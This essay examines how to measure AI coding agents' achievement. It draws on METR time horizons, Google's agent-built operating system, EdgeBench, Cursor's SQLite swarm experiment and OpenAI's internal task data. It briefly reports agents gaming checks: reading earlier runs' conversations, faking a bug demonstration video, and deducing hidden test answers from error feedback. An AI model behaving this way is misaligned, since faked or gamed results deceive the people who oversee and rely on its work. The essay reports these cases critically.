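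Nobody can rule out such an error yet. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Assigning people that way would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. In a note, the METR author reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks had no human baselines, so a consistent error in the estimates could have distorted the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

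The note's author still stands by the long-run trend and considers it more important than any single model's horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

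METR's 80% horizons are even less reliable, because its curve has only two adjustable parameters. Better results on difficult tasks can flatten the whole curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, concludes that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

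### Extending the trend to months and years

The 2025 paper's trend implied that AI systems would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach it in mid-2027.

Past data can't show whether time horizons will keep growing at the same pace. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR uses steady exponential growth because that model fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up toward infinity, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

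The meaning of a horizon of several years is also unclear. People usually work with others on projects that last for months, while the tasks behind METR's original trend are self-contained and involve no interaction with a person. An agent with a three-year horizon might need a manager's usual feedback to replace someone on a three-year project, or it might need no feedback. The METR author writes in the note that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two cases.

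## The finished result and the human labour behind it

How much human help agents get also matters for builds that companies have already announced. Someone may have spent weeks preparing a run that the company calls autonomous, and neither the agents' running hours nor the token bill includes that time. Critics of such announcements would rather ask what the finished software does, how well it works, and how much human work it took.

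### An operating system for $917

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that agents in Antigravity 2.0, its app for running coding agents, had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". The run used 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and over 2.6 billion tokens, which would cost $916.92 at Google's prices. Google played the video game Doom on the system to show that it worked.

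Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published a critique the same week. They call the single-prompt claim misleading because the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long, which Google discloses halfway through its post. They want to know how many attempts the prompt took to write and how specific its instructions were.

Google's wording is ambiguous, though. The phrase comes from a passage about how Google organized its agents, so many of those lines may be standing instructions for the agents' roles, such as how one agent should review another's code, which Google can reuse on its next project. But if the lines describe how this operating system should manage memory or read a keyboard, people had already done much of the design. Google didn't publish the text, so outsiders couldn't tell which kind of instructions it contained.

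The scaffold had seven roles. Some agents planned or wrote code, others reviewed it, and an auditor looked for faked results, such as code that prints the answer a test expects. A scheduled job checked for stalled agents so that the system could shut them down and replace them. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether Google had tuned the scaffold to the operating system task. Google has a partial answer, since it reports that its agent teams also built a photo editor and a messaging app. It also offered the same setup to customers on a $200-a-month plan, who could try it on projects Google hadn't chosen.

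The published run followed earlier attempts. The first time the agents got the system to build from start to finish, they did it suspiciously quickly, and Google found that they had been reading conversations from past runs, which its staff had forgotten to clear. The team added safeguards against cheating and started again. The published run was probably the fourth or later, after at least two past runs and the one with the cheating. Four runs at the same price would cost about $3,700.

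Even that leaves out staff time. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $917 pays for about six hours of skilled work, and the people who designed the scaffold, wrote thousands of lines of prompts and investigated the cheating almost certainly spent longer. Google doesn't report their hours. It says that nobody guided or corrected the agents during the final run, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that the company doesn't define human intervention or say whether anyone approved actions or restarted agents by hand.

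Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost and the token count, but Google released neither the code nor the logs. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge the quality of the code or find out whether the agents had copied it. Copying is a concern because simple operating systems are a common student project and many are available online. Google raised this concern itself but reported no comparison with existing code.

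Google published a short video, but a video is weak evidence without the code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to prove which change had introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it, but it had recorded the video in an artificial environment designed to fake the bug. Google's staff watched their own system run, so they knew much more than someone who sees only the recording.

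Google acknowledged that the code is below the standard of veteran developers and that the system lacks floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimals) and sandboxing (isolating programs from one another). A fair summary is that agents built a basic operating system that can run Doom, after several attempts and an unknown amount of human preparation.

Rabanser and colleagues still think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected that claims nobody can check don't support this conclusion. The conclusion doesn't hold for individual agents, since Google needed a scheduled job to replace the ones that hung. But if Google's account is accurate, the team of agents as a whole recovered without human help, which is what matters to someone who wants to leave it running unattended.

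They call such tests open-world evaluations, meaning long real-world tasks that an experimenter usually runs once and then describes. They consider benchmarks effectively impossible for these tasks, partly because of the cost, and want independent evaluators to run the tests more rigorously than AI companies do.

### Where people's time goes

People can put time into an autonomous build at seven points:

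- writing the specification
- supplying the tests
- designing the scaffold
- setting up and studying earlier runs that they abandon
- steering the agents
- reviewing the code
- repairing the result

On a large project, even a few minutes of human work per item add up. *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes a production application of 861,601 lines built between March and July 2026. The project included 696 user stories (short descriptions of something a user should be able to do) and 779 merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the code). If, for illustration, each story took ten minutes to write and each pull request took 15 minutes to review, that would be 116 hours of writing and 195 hours of review, or about two months of full-time work.

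To read all the code in five months, or about 870 working hours, one person would have to read nearly 1,000 lines an hour and do nothing else. Willison (2026) reports a faster project, in which a swarm of agents building an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services made 29,684 commits (recorded changes) in three weeks, or almost one a minute around the clock.

Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* uses "dark factory" for a setup that ships code no human has read. He argues that writing, testing and scanning code now cost almost nothing, while human review remains expensive and hard to scale. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, says review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once agents wrote the code. Fortune (2026) reports that a team of Claude instances now reviews the changes there, but a human still approves them. The software company StrongDM goes further and forbids people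 to write or review code. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description, in which specifications and scenarios guide the agents. People still have to decide what those specifications and scenarios contain.

Skipping code review can work if people put enough effort into testing. Luu spent a decade at the chip designer Centaur, which didn't review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It had about as many test engineers as developers, and about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Thorough testing takes much less effort with agents, but Luu finds that they choose tests badly without human direction. Their fuzzers, programs that try large numbers of random inputs, find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases.

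The startup Twill shows how much of a factory's output can go into such checks. Two engineers run agents that write most of the code, which must pass automated tests. Cate (2026), in *Is the software factory working?*, reports that the number of pull requests rose 24-fold in about six months. Features fell from 66% to 16% of pull requests, while "guardrails", the tests and other checks that keep the agents' work in order, rose from 12% to 36%. Feature pull requests therefore grew about sixfold and guardrail pull requests 72-fold. The later features were also bigger, so the sixfold figure doesn't measure how much more the company delivered. Cate instead looks at the main features in the monthly board report, which in September included a referral program and a business dashboard.

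*Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) also describes agent tasks at Twill that stall at about 80% complete, which a person has to find and get finished. For large features, a person now reviews a written specification before the agents start on the pieces.

LaunchDarkly, which makes tools for releasing software, used agents to rebuild its web interface. It planned 22 phases and built an automated system to work on them continuously and in parallel. That system failed, so the company discarded it and went through the phases one by one with a person closely involved. The 22 phases grew to 34 as the team found things it had missed. The result was about 39,000 lines of code for roughly $7,000. All the company's staff now use the new interface, but the team was still fixing small inconsistencies before giving it to customers.

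At $150 an hour, $7,000 pays for about 47 hours of human work, or 82 minutes per phase. People's time cost more than the agents did if they spent longer than that on each phase, which seems likely when a phase was an entire feature with thousands of lines.

### One project in detail

*Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (Maganti, 2026) is one of the few accounts that report human hours. Maganti, a software engineer, spent about 250 hours of evenings, weekends and vacation days building developer tools for SQLite, a widely used database. The tools needed a parser that reads queries exactly as SQLite does, although SQLite has no formal specification for parsing them.

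In January, Maganti left almost all the design and coding to Claude Code. By the end of the month the tools worked, and the agent had written more than 500 tests. But the code was so tangled that Maganti didn't understand large parts of it, and new test cases kept showing that whole components had the wrong design. Maganti threw the code away and started again, this time making all the design decisions and reviewing every change. The first public version came out in mid-March.

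The time the agent saved depended on the kind of work. SQLite has more than 400 grammar rules, and Maganti knew exactly what the code for each should produce, so checking one took a minute or two. At that rate, 400 rules would take 7 to 13 hours. An extension for a code editor would normally have required a day or two of study before work could begin, but with the agent it was working within an hour. The agent did badly at designing the interface that other programmers would use. No test could show whether the interface was pleasant to use, and Maganti spent several days fixing it by hand.

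The subscription cost £200 a month, or £600 for three months. Maganti's 250 hours would be worth $37,500 at METR's rate, so the subscription was only a few percent of the full cost.

### Net human time saved

To find out how much labor a build saved, one has to subtract the work people put into it:

net human time saved = effort replaced − preparation − supervision − repair

Effort replaced is the time people would otherwise have spent producing the working parts of the build. Preparation covers the specification, tests, scaffold and any abandoned runs. Supervision covers steering and review, and repair covers whatever people fix afterwards.

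The human effort that an agent replaces is easy to overstate. In an exploratory study of time savings, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate from transcripts how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do an agent's work. It told the model to leave out failed tasks, abandoned work, and the setup of the agents themselves. If a person spends ten hours on an approach that fails, those hours should count as effort spent but not as effort replaced.

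In this invented example, a company announces a build "worth" 400 hours of human work. The first column of hours shows what readers may assume from the announcement, and the other two show what may have happened.

| | As announced | Smooth build | Troubled build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort replaced | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Specification | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Tests | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Scaffold | 0 | 10 | 60 |
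| Abandoned runs | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Steering and review | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Repair | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Net hours saved | 400 | 250 | −50 |

The smooth build could need up to 300 hours of repair before the saving disappeared.

If the troubled build's scaffold can serve ten projects, only six of the scaffold's 60 hours should count towards each one. The build then saves 4 hours instead of losing 50. The same reasoning applies to Google's thousands of lines of prompts, which represent much less labour per project if they work for a messaging app as well as an operating system.

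Both sides of the subtraction also have to cover the same work. A team without agents would need a specification too. If the 400 hours cover only coding and testing, and the team would have spent the same 30 hours on the specification, those 30 hours should not be subtracted, and the smooth build saves 280 hours.

The formula measures labor saved, which can differ greatly from the software's value. Maganti says the SQLite tools wouldn't exist without AI, so the effort replaced was zero and the net saving was minus 250 hours, but Maganti got the tools after wanting them for eight years.

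Human time spent on repair is the hardest to measure because repair may never end. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, describes agents converting 185,000 lines of its C code into 340,000 lines of Rust. In the same period of a little over three weeks, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the Rust versions have none of those fixes. Checking that 200 fixes had been carried over correctly would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each, and Stenberg expects another 200 fixes in the following month.

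In *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, Shore (2026) suggests tracking the cost of change, which rises when code is hard to maintain because new features take longer to write and bugs take longer to fix. Many people told him that heavy use of AI produces code that humans have trouble understanding, but they disagreed about whether this matters if AI also does the maintenance. Shore finds little evidence either way. A net saving calculated when a build finishes may therefore change once later maintenance is counted.

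### Judging and comparing results

Testing what the finished software can do is a better start than counting the agents' hours, but the results still need a scale to be judged against. If an operating system can run Doom, it can load a program, draw on the screen and read the keyboard, but this is almost no evidence that it is secure or would keep running for a month.

A pass rate depends on who chose the tests. A parser that handles every simple query and fails on every nested one scores 90% on a suite with 90 simple queries and 10 nested ones, but 50% on a suite with equal numbers of each. Luu adds that for almost any real problem, two programs can pass the same strict tests and one can still be better than the other. The interface Maganti had to redesign is an example.

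A single run also shows little about which system is better, because results vary between runs. When Luu repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to speed up the same piece of code, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.075, where a score of 1 means no speedup. That is larger than the 0.069 difference between the average scores of the best and worst GPT setups Luu tested. Google reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash built the operating system and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't. Without knowing how many attempts each model had, readers can't tell how much of that difference was luck.

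Comparing different products is even harder. Google's agents built an operating system that runs Doom, and LaunchDarkly's agents helped build a web interface that a whole company uses. No test suite covers both, so a list of their features can't show which was the larger achievement. They could be compared by how long skilled people would have needed to build each one, or by what a customer would pay for it. The first measure is human-equivalent effort, which is hard to estimate.

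The hours people spent on a build are much easier to establish, because the people who worked them can record them. Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler would be easier to judge if their builders had published those hours. Maganti had a project journal, coding transcripts and a history of changes to draw on, and a company with a team of engineers could keep similar records in a few minutes a day.

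## Whether more time, tokens or agents buy more achievement

Few builders publish how many hours people worked on a project, so readers tend to judge a build by how long it ran, how many tokens it used or how many agents took part. These inputs can measure achievement only if output rises predictably with them. If doubling the running time reliably produced only 1.2 times as much software, a reader could still estimate the output from the running time.

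### What twelve hours buy

The largest test of running time is *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that ByteDance's AI research team published in July. Its 134 tasks cover science, software engineering, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Some are software builds, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. The recorded estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours per task and go up to 320.

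Five models worked on the tasks for 12 hours at a time, with three runs planned for each task. The study covers about 38,000 hours of agents' work in total. An agent could submit its work at any point to a separate judge program, which ran hidden tests and returned a score or a list of errors. The researchers tracked each run's best score so far, which could level off but not drop.

Averaged over all the tasks, the scores follow an S-shaped curve:

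score(t) = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / t)^β)

Here t is the running time, the midpoint is when a model reaches half its ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. The mean R² is 0.998, so the curve accounts for almost all of the variation in the average score over time.

| Average score (0–100) after | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
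| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39 points in the first two hours and added 12.3 in the next ten, so running six times as long raised its score to about 1.3 times the two-hour result. A rough fit of the formula to Opus 4.8's average scores gives a ceiling of about 55 and predicts about 53 after 24 hours. The researchers warn against treating a fitted ceiling as a permanent limit, because with more time an agent may become able to do new parts of a task.

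Opus 4.8 also did about as well in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in twelve, so running hours aren't comparable across models. The difference between generations is larger. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so any estimate of progress per running hour goes out of date within months.

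The researchers' explanation for the curve is that each finished piece of a task helps with the missing ones, as a program that runs makes it possible to find its bugs. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, progress depends on x, which supplies the tools, and on 1 − x, which is what remains to be done:

dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The curve uses the logarithm of time on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the flattening itself. The fitted curve had a typical error of 0.39 points, and three other S-shaped curves with different explanations came within 0.02 points of that.

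### Single tasks

The neat curve appears only when the researchers average over many tasks, but someone judging a build is looking at just one. All five models scored 100 on writing a program that processes streams of data and zero on a physics simulation. Opus 4.8 had the highest average score but scored zero on a redesign of the server software PocketBase, where GPT-5.5 scored 62.5.

The same model can score very differently on the same task when given the same number of hours. GLM-5.1 had two valid runs at writing a compiler for the language Lua, and the published average and spread imply that one scored about 82 and the other about zero.

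Progress within a run is also uneven. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, and only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump, which could not have been predicted from elapsed time alone, came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent calibrated its model of the two black holes.

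More time also gives an agent more chances to exploit the tests. While developing a task about predicting the flow behind a cylinder, the researchers found that an agent had worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported on more than 400 submissions. It got a perfect score of 1.000 without solving the physics, while the best submission that used a physical model got 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks where they found such problems. Without similar checks, a builder may see the score rise with running time even though the software is no better.

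### Agents early, people late

Agents and people also benefit differently from extra time. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave both the same machine learning research engineering problems. Agents did better than people with a two-hour budget but worse with eight hours. In July 2026, METR still thought that agents generally do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, which it calls the "tortoise-hare" pattern (METR, 2026).

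Even if an agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, spending another $1,000 on the agent may not produce the same gain again. METR compares an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent makes those improvements quickly and cheaply, leaving little for a second agent of the same kind, but a person can go on to make others that the agents can't find.

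That would explain METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents were better value than people only up to about $3,000 of spending. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which might have done better. METR expects agents to eventually beat people at every budget.

### More tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that newer models benefit more from a large token budget than older ones do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising agents' budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On hacking tasks, a twentyfold increase, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the best models' 80% time horizon (a measure of task length) about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

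These returns look much better than those on EdgeBench, but the two scales aren't comparable. A sevenfold increase in task length might mean that an agent completes only a few more of a test's tasks. Extra tokens also didn't help on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps mostly where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

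AISI also provides the best argument for tokens as a measure of achievement. For 289 software and hacking tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. This minimum rose with the human time, from millions of tokens for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A company's claim to have completed a month-long project with very few tokens therefore deserves scrutiny.

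A week's work may require a billion tokens, but using that many doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed. For each task, AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so its figures leave out failures and less efficient successes. It also found considerable variation around the trend.

### One database at very different prices

Another way to test input measures is to keep the task fixed and change the system. Cursor did this in July 2026, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The company gave the same task, models and time budget to the swarm design from its browser project and to a new design. The agents had to write the database SQLite from scratch in Rust, using its 835-page manual. They had no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access.

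Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed. After each run, Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating and shortcuts.

The new swarm still has planner and worker agents, but the planners now record their design decisions in shared documents. If two workers change the same part of a file, a neutral third agent combines their changes. If a file grows too large, the system blocks further changes to it until another agent splits it into smaller files.

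After four hours, the new swarm's databases passed 73–85% of the suite, depending on the models, while the old swarm's passed 11–77%. The new swarm did better with every set of models, and all its runs later reached 100%. The old swarm's run with the model Grok 4.5 went so badly that Cursor paused it after less than two hours.

The old run made 68,000 commits, at about 70 times the pace of the new swarm, but it also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 different agents worked on a single file and caused 7,771 conflicts there. The new run needed nine packages, while the old run ended up with 54, including three for the same database language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work.

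Line counts were just as misleading. With Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole suite, the old one with 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one with 9,908. Boehm's formula for estimating effort from code size would give about 190 person-months for the old swarm's database and about 27 for the new one's.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. The costs in this table come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

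| Planner | Worker | Cost | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 run cost almost eight times as much as the cheapest run and used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion. If achievement were measured in dollars, GPT-5.5 would appear to have built something eight times as big. Cursor also ran Fable 5 in both roles, which cost $20,057, but graded that run only informally.

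Part of the saving came from using an expensive model only where it mattered. In the cheapest run, Opus 4.8 produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. The workers cost $411, compared with $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run. The Decoder attributes that gap almost entirely to price, which doesn't fit its own token totals. The GPT-5.5 run used 5.7 times as many tokens at an average price only about 1.4 times as high, so most of the difference in the total bill came from the extra tokens.

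The choice of planner also affects how much work the worker agents do. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but Lin reports that it planned so briefly that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers then used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost two-thirds more.

"Similar quality" here means similar answers to queries. The four databases could still differ a lot in whether they recover from a crash, handle heavy simultaneous use or stop two programs from writing to the same file at once, none of which the suite tests, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). Lin also gives only one result for each combination, and Cursor has a commercial interest in its new swarm and in Composer, its own model. But luck and commercial bias seem unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in cost between databases that all passed millions of queries. The experiment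 is direct evidence that spending doesn't measure achievement across systems.

### A hundred agents

Multiplying agents by weeks assumes that each agent moves the project as far as it would alone. That can't be true of serial work, which has to happen in order. For example, nobody can write the code that reads a database row until somebody has decided how the database stores it. Other work is parallel, so several agents can do it at the same time, such as writing the functions for handling dates and the functions for handling text.

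Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of agents. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 weeks, and 90 of those weeks are parallel work, so p is 0.9. With N = 100, the parallel part takes 0.9 weeks but the serial part still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 9.2. A builder might count each week with 100 agents as 100 agent-weeks, but it advances the project by about nine single-agent weeks at most.

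| Parallel share of the work | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | No limit on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the other 99 agents sat idle during the serial part, active hours would exclude their waiting time and so measure the useful work much more closely. But agents with nothing useful to do often stay active anyway, as the 68,000 commits in Cursor's old swarm suggest, and those hours count in full.

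The parallel share makes a large difference in real projects. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. If 90% of that work was parallel, the 11 days were equivalent to at most 96 days of a single agent's work. If 99% was parallel, they could have been equivalent to about 430. The share is probably closer to 99% for translating existing code file by file, but it can't be determined from the number of agents and the length of the run alone.

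*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five coding agents. Each job had 20 parts, assigned in advance so the agents didn't have to negotiate, and the researchers varied how many parts depended on others. Jobs with a parallel share of 0.9 sped up the most, and jobs with a share of 0.2 hardly sped up at all. Even the highly parallel jobs typically ran only about 2.2 times as fast as with one agent, significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit.

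Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of coordination, which grows with the team. Mieczkowski and colleagues open with a famous remark by the software engineer Fred Brooks: "Adding manpower to a late software project, makes it later." An invented extension of the formula shows how this can happen. Suppose each additional agent adds 0.1% of the original job in conflicts to resolve and messages to read:

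speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N + 0.001 × N)

When p is 0.9, ten agents give a speed-up of 5.0, thirty give about 6.3, and a hundred give only 4.8. Going from thirty agents to a hundred therefore slows the project and more than triples the agent-hours.

Merge conflicts account for much of the overhead of coordinating parallel agents. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites recent studies in which simultaneous changes to the same code remained a main cause of failure unless the system explicitly kept agents' work separate and controlled how it was merged. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), parallel agents also wrote 82–189% more code than sequential agents on the same tasks. The programs ran faster, but code quality was 7.7% lower. The extra code could make a whole job take longer, even though the parallel agents wrote each character faster on five of the six tasks.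 Only tasks with closely connected parts showed true coordination overhead.

### Many attempts at the same job

Agents don't have to coordinate if each one attempts the whole job independently, so adding more agents doesn't hinder the others. Each extra attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

However, a hundred week-long attempts use 100 agent-weeks and still produce, at best, the program that one lucky agent built in a week. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the expected cost of a success, which METR lists among its measures of ability. If an attempt costs $200 and has a 5% chance of success, the expected cost of a success is $4,000.

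Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns, because the system can't solve some problems however often it tries. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. The second thousandfold increase in tries roughly doubled the share of problems solved.

Someone also has to find the successful attempt. Tests can do this for a compiler, but if a hundred agents each design a game and a person plays every version for half an hour, choosing takes 50 hours of human time. Agents don't reliably judge their own attempts. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the attempts agents chose were consistently worse than the best ones available.

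*EdgeBench* compares one long run with repeated attempts. Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks, and either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the repeated attempts 36.1. *EdgeBench* concludes that the agent was building on its earlier work, since luck alone would have helped the separate attempts just as much. But six agents could make those attempts in parallel and finish in two hours. Both setups use 12 agent-hours per task, so the better choice depends on whether the customer prefers 6.9 more points or a result ten hours sooner.

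### Where input does track output

Hours, tokens and money are reasonable guides to progress when the system and the task stay the same and somebody has already measured the returns. Under these conditions, EdgeBench fitted each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours and forecast the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. These forecasts were for the average of all 134 tasks, and a single project needs its own curve.

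A team can plot how many tests its software passes as spending rises. If the first $1,000 takes a project to 80% of its tests and the next $1,000 to 85%, the team has some basis for deciding whether to spend another $1,000. It can't use these results to judge what a competitor would achieve with the same money, or what it would achieve itself after switching to another model or scaffold. The comparison is also valid only if the tests stay the same and the agents haven't learned to exploit them.

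Stopping a long run early doesn't necessarily show what a short one would have achieved. METR notes that a worker who expects a week will plan differently from one who expects a day. An agent with a week might spend the first day on a careful design and have no working software by the end of it.

EdgeBench's longest runs, which covered 18 tasks and two models, lasted 72 hours, far less than the best-known builds. Carlini's compiler took two weeks, and the longest MirrorCode run took 19 days. Extending EdgeBench's three-day curve to those durations would assume that no new problems, such as a design that can't support later features, appear after the third day.

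## Whether human-time figures from benchmarks hold in real work

An agent that can rebuild a program that would take an engineer a month may still fail at other month-long jobs. METR's November 2026 update put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 40 hours, and agents have rebuilt MirrorCode programs that might take a person weeks. But in October, without human help, agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

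OpenAI has published evidence for both views. In September, it announced that its agents could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the October figure, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task can still fail at most of the shorter tasks people give it.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's November study sorts the tasks its researchers delegated by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes reports the share that agents completed without human intervention:

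| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed a person on these tasks. OpenAI explained in September that the task lengths are estimates and that an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It has since updated its method, but if it still leaves them out, the effect on the reported success rate could be large. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and agents completed 32 of the other 70, the reported rate would be 46%, while the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

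Fortune mistook human time for agent running time when it covered the September figures. It said the four-to-eight-hour tasks "took agents" that long, but an agent might have finished such a task in 40 minutes.

Some of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks may have succeeded after a researcher helped. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that proportion still held in October, when agents finished 35% of tasks in this band alone, the total success rate would be above 70%. The proportion has probably fallen since September, but the total could still be well above 35%. Udinmwen's 75% failure rate for complex inference coding likewise counts every task that agents didn't finish alone as a failure.

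The Rundown AI compares OpenAI's measure with a different one from Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighting tasks by human working time. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still need help with nearly every task, so comparing the 26% with OpenAI's 46% can't establish which company has the better agents.

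### Which tasks people delegate

The results vary more by kind of work than by task length. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Human time may be a poor guide to the difficulty of monitoring, since a person who watches a training run for three hours spends much of that time waiting.

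A change in the mix of tasks can therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks to 50%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI's mix moved in this direction. OpenAI singled out two kinds of agent use for their growth between January and August, monitoring and technical help, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output.

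Researchers may also have learned which requests agents handle well and stopped making the others. But people who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight human hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If users have similarly moved to harder tasks within the two-to-four-hour band, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

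OpenAI says its figures don't isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by giving each new model the same set of past requests. The 46% is still a useful description of what happened to the tasks that researchers chose to delegate in October. It probably overstates the share of all the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that agents would complete, because people usually don't delegate work they expect an agent to do badly.

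### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's data imply. Naam attributes the gap to the use of benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as a success or a failure, which favors tidy problems over the messier ones in real jobs.

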